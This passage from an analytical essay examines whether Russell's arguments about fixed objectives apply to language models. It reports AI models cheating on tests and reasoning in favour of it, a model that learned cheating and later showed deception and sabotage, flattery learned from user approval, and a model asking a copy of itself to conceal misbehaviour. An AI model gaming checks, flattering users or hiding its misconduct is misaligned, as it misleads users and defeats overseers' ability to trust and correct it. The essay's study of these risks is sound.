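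Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 1 and a cheat would earn 2, but the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of trying the cheat in each episode. Over 5,000 episodes, the agent has about a 61 percent chance of never trying it. Nothing then leads the algorithm to make cheating more likely, and training ends with an honest agent even though cheating scores higher. A perfect search for the bounded-optimal program would have found the cheat.

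How reassuring this is depends on how agents find ways to cheat. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests and how people get around them, so they don't have to discover loopholes by accident. In Thaman's experiments, the models explicitly reasoned in favour of cheating in 72 percent of the episodes where they cheated, often describing it as a sensible way to solve the problem.

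Later experiments support part of Turner's argument. The agent did not cheat in 42.9 percent of Prasad and colleagues' runs. In tasks with the same structure, the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes ignored it, whereas a consistent maximizer of the public score would have taken it whenever it could. However, about two thirds of the runs without cheating came from the task with coin-flip labels, where the cheating rate was only 16.3 percent. Without that task, the overall cheating rate rises to 77.5 percent.

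Nobody was training the models during any of these tests, so cheating earned no reward in the technical sense. The models had brought a habit or goal from training, such as making a checker accept their work. They resemble the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, except that their learned behaviour happens to follow the scorer closely.

Such habits can also spread. Thaman describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later showed deception and sabotage in some other tests. If a model sabotages work unrelated to its training score, maximizing that score does not explain its behaviour. This supports Turner's description of training, but it isn't reassuring about safety.

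### Working out what the user wants

Another objection is that language models already do much of what Russell asks. The text they imitate comes from millions of people with different aims, so predicting it well requires guessing from context who is writing and why. An assistant built from such a model uses the same ability when it guesses what a vague request means or asks the user to clarify it. Its objective then seems to start out uncertain and become clearer as the user gives evidence of what they want.

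The idea fits the restated definition of bounded optimality quite well. Let θ be what a user wants, and let the machine see only the user's messages. If the training score depends on θ, the best program will usually infer θ from those messages. The scoring rule is fixed, but so was the designer's rule in an assistance game, so a fixed training score is not enough to show that a system belongs to the standard model.

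It matters most whether the score depends on what the user wants or only on what the user approves of at the time. Suppose that 30 percent of users hold a false belief about some yes-or-no question, and that every user gives an answer 1 if it agrees with them and 0 if it doesn't. A program that always tells the truth averages 0.7. A program that guesses what each user believes and agrees with it scores higher if its guesses are right more than 70 percent of the time, so it becomes less truthful as it gets better at understanding users.

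In an interview with ERR Novaator, Russell attributes chatbots' flattery to reinforcement learning that trained them to please users, even with false answers. He proposes machines that are never completely certain of their objective and that consider everyone's interests, not just the user's.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic about agents built from language models. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they point out that such agents store their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them, and act as though they had beliefs and desires. A person who finds a bad goal can change it, which is an advantage over a goal buried in a network's parameters, provided the agent acts on its written goals. But the warnings in Prasad and colleagues' instructions were also in plain English, and the agents still took the shortcut more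 than half the time.

A language model's guesses about people may also be wrong. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans’ in an Open-Ended Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task, and the models' choices differed substantially from people's. One task can't show how well models understand requests in general, but the result is a reason to check before letting a model stand in for the person.

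### What Russell says about language models

In his 2023 testimony, Russell distinguished language models from ordinary cases of the standard model. He applied the King Midas problem to social media systems, whose objective, getting more clicks, is known. He said language models were "worse" because nobody knows what their objectives are.

People choose their words to achieve something, such as persuading a reader or getting someone to marry them. Russell argues that a network that learns to imitate those words may also learn to pursue the same goals when a conversation calls for them. His example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Because the training text has many authors, the goals may also conflict. The same model might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and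 another that it is a hoax.

Russell acknowledged that this was only a possibility. In If Anyone Builds It, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* gives a reason to doubt it: a system can learn to predict and imitate an angry person without being angry, much as an actress can play anger. This is right about feelings but matters less for control, because a model that reliably produces the words that would break up a marriage is a problem for people whether it has that goal or is only acting.

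Russell has since become more critical. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as calling the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". In an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he discussed OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal, and that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He also said that the standard model worked in laboratories because robots there could do so little. He called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

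The King Midas problem and the worry about imitation are separate criticisms. Only the first is an objection to fixed objectives, and it concerns the scores that developers choose for reinforcement learning. The worry about imitation concerns goals that nobody chose, which a perfect reward model would not necessarily remove.

### Settling for acceptable behaviour

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes a weaker standard than perfect alignment for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as broadly capable as animals or people. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. Minai thinks people should expect no more from such agents than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

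Minai separates the attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience and honesty, from those that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning. A robot that looks after people in a nursing home will meet situations that nobody foresaw, so it needs to make its own plans. But an agent that can make its own plans can also deceive and disobey. Minai concludes that the tradeoff is unavoidable, and that no agent can be both perfectly safe and generally intelligent.

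The argument does not justify its step from what an agent can do to what it will do. An honest accountant, for example, knows how to commit fraud but does not commit it. Minai's stronger reason is that an agent that keeps learning may lose its original values, and testing before release cannot rule this out.

Despite its name, bounded alignment comes from Simon's bounded rationality, not bounded optimality. It sets a threshold rather than requiring the best program, and it includes no machine M. The threshold is also vague about which failures are tolerable. If an agent has ten million conversations a day and 99.99 percent of them are acceptable, a thousand are not. A thousand rude answers would be tolerable, but a single answer that helped someone release a dangerous virus would not be, and the definition counts each failure equally. A designer would need to score how bad each failure is,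 which brings back the problem of specifying U.

Minai also objects that developers first train a very capable network on huge amounts of data and only then teach it how to behave, which he compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the beginning, in stages, as people do with children. This approach addresses Russell's worry about imitation more directly than a better reward model would, but Minai proposes it as a research direction and does not test it.

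### Which parts of the argument carry over?

The distinction between written and intended objectives applies directly to training, because developers select networks by a score. The results on wrong objectives concern what such selection can produce, whatever goal the network ends up with. Turner's argument doesn't weaken this point, because reinforcement learning will make cheating more likely if a cheat earns a high score and the agent tries it often enough, even if the network has no concept of reward.

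Limited computation still matters too, and can sometimes favor cheating. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, and suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. Each task had a limit of 15 minutes. If honest work would take 20 minutes and score 1, while a shortcut would take one minute and score 0.9, the best program that can finish in time uses the shortcut. A model that works twice as fast would finish the honest work in 10 minutes and score 1. Faster hardware can therefore make the honest option available, as it does here, or the harmful one, as in the example with r₄, and designers of current systems have to expect both effects.

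Bounded optimality applies to current AI systems only as a standard for judging them. Nobody has shown that a trained language model is the best program its hardware could run. A developer who replaced the tests would also be measuring the model against a different standard, as METR's three results illustrate.

The claim that a machine will protect its fixed objective is much less well supported. It depends on the finished program pursuing one objective consistently, but the cheating rates vary with the task, the instructions and even between repeated runs. There are still warning signs, such as METR's report that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was easy to detect, and says it might worry more if future models showed much less of it. If developers trained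 a model by penalising detected cheating, an honest program and one that hid its cheating perfectly would get the same score.

Russell's remedy is partly in place, since language models infer what people want and can ask when unsure. But current training mostly lacks a score that depends on θ. Raters and automatic tests reward answers that look right, so learning more about the user raises a model's score only if the raters or tests can detect the difference.
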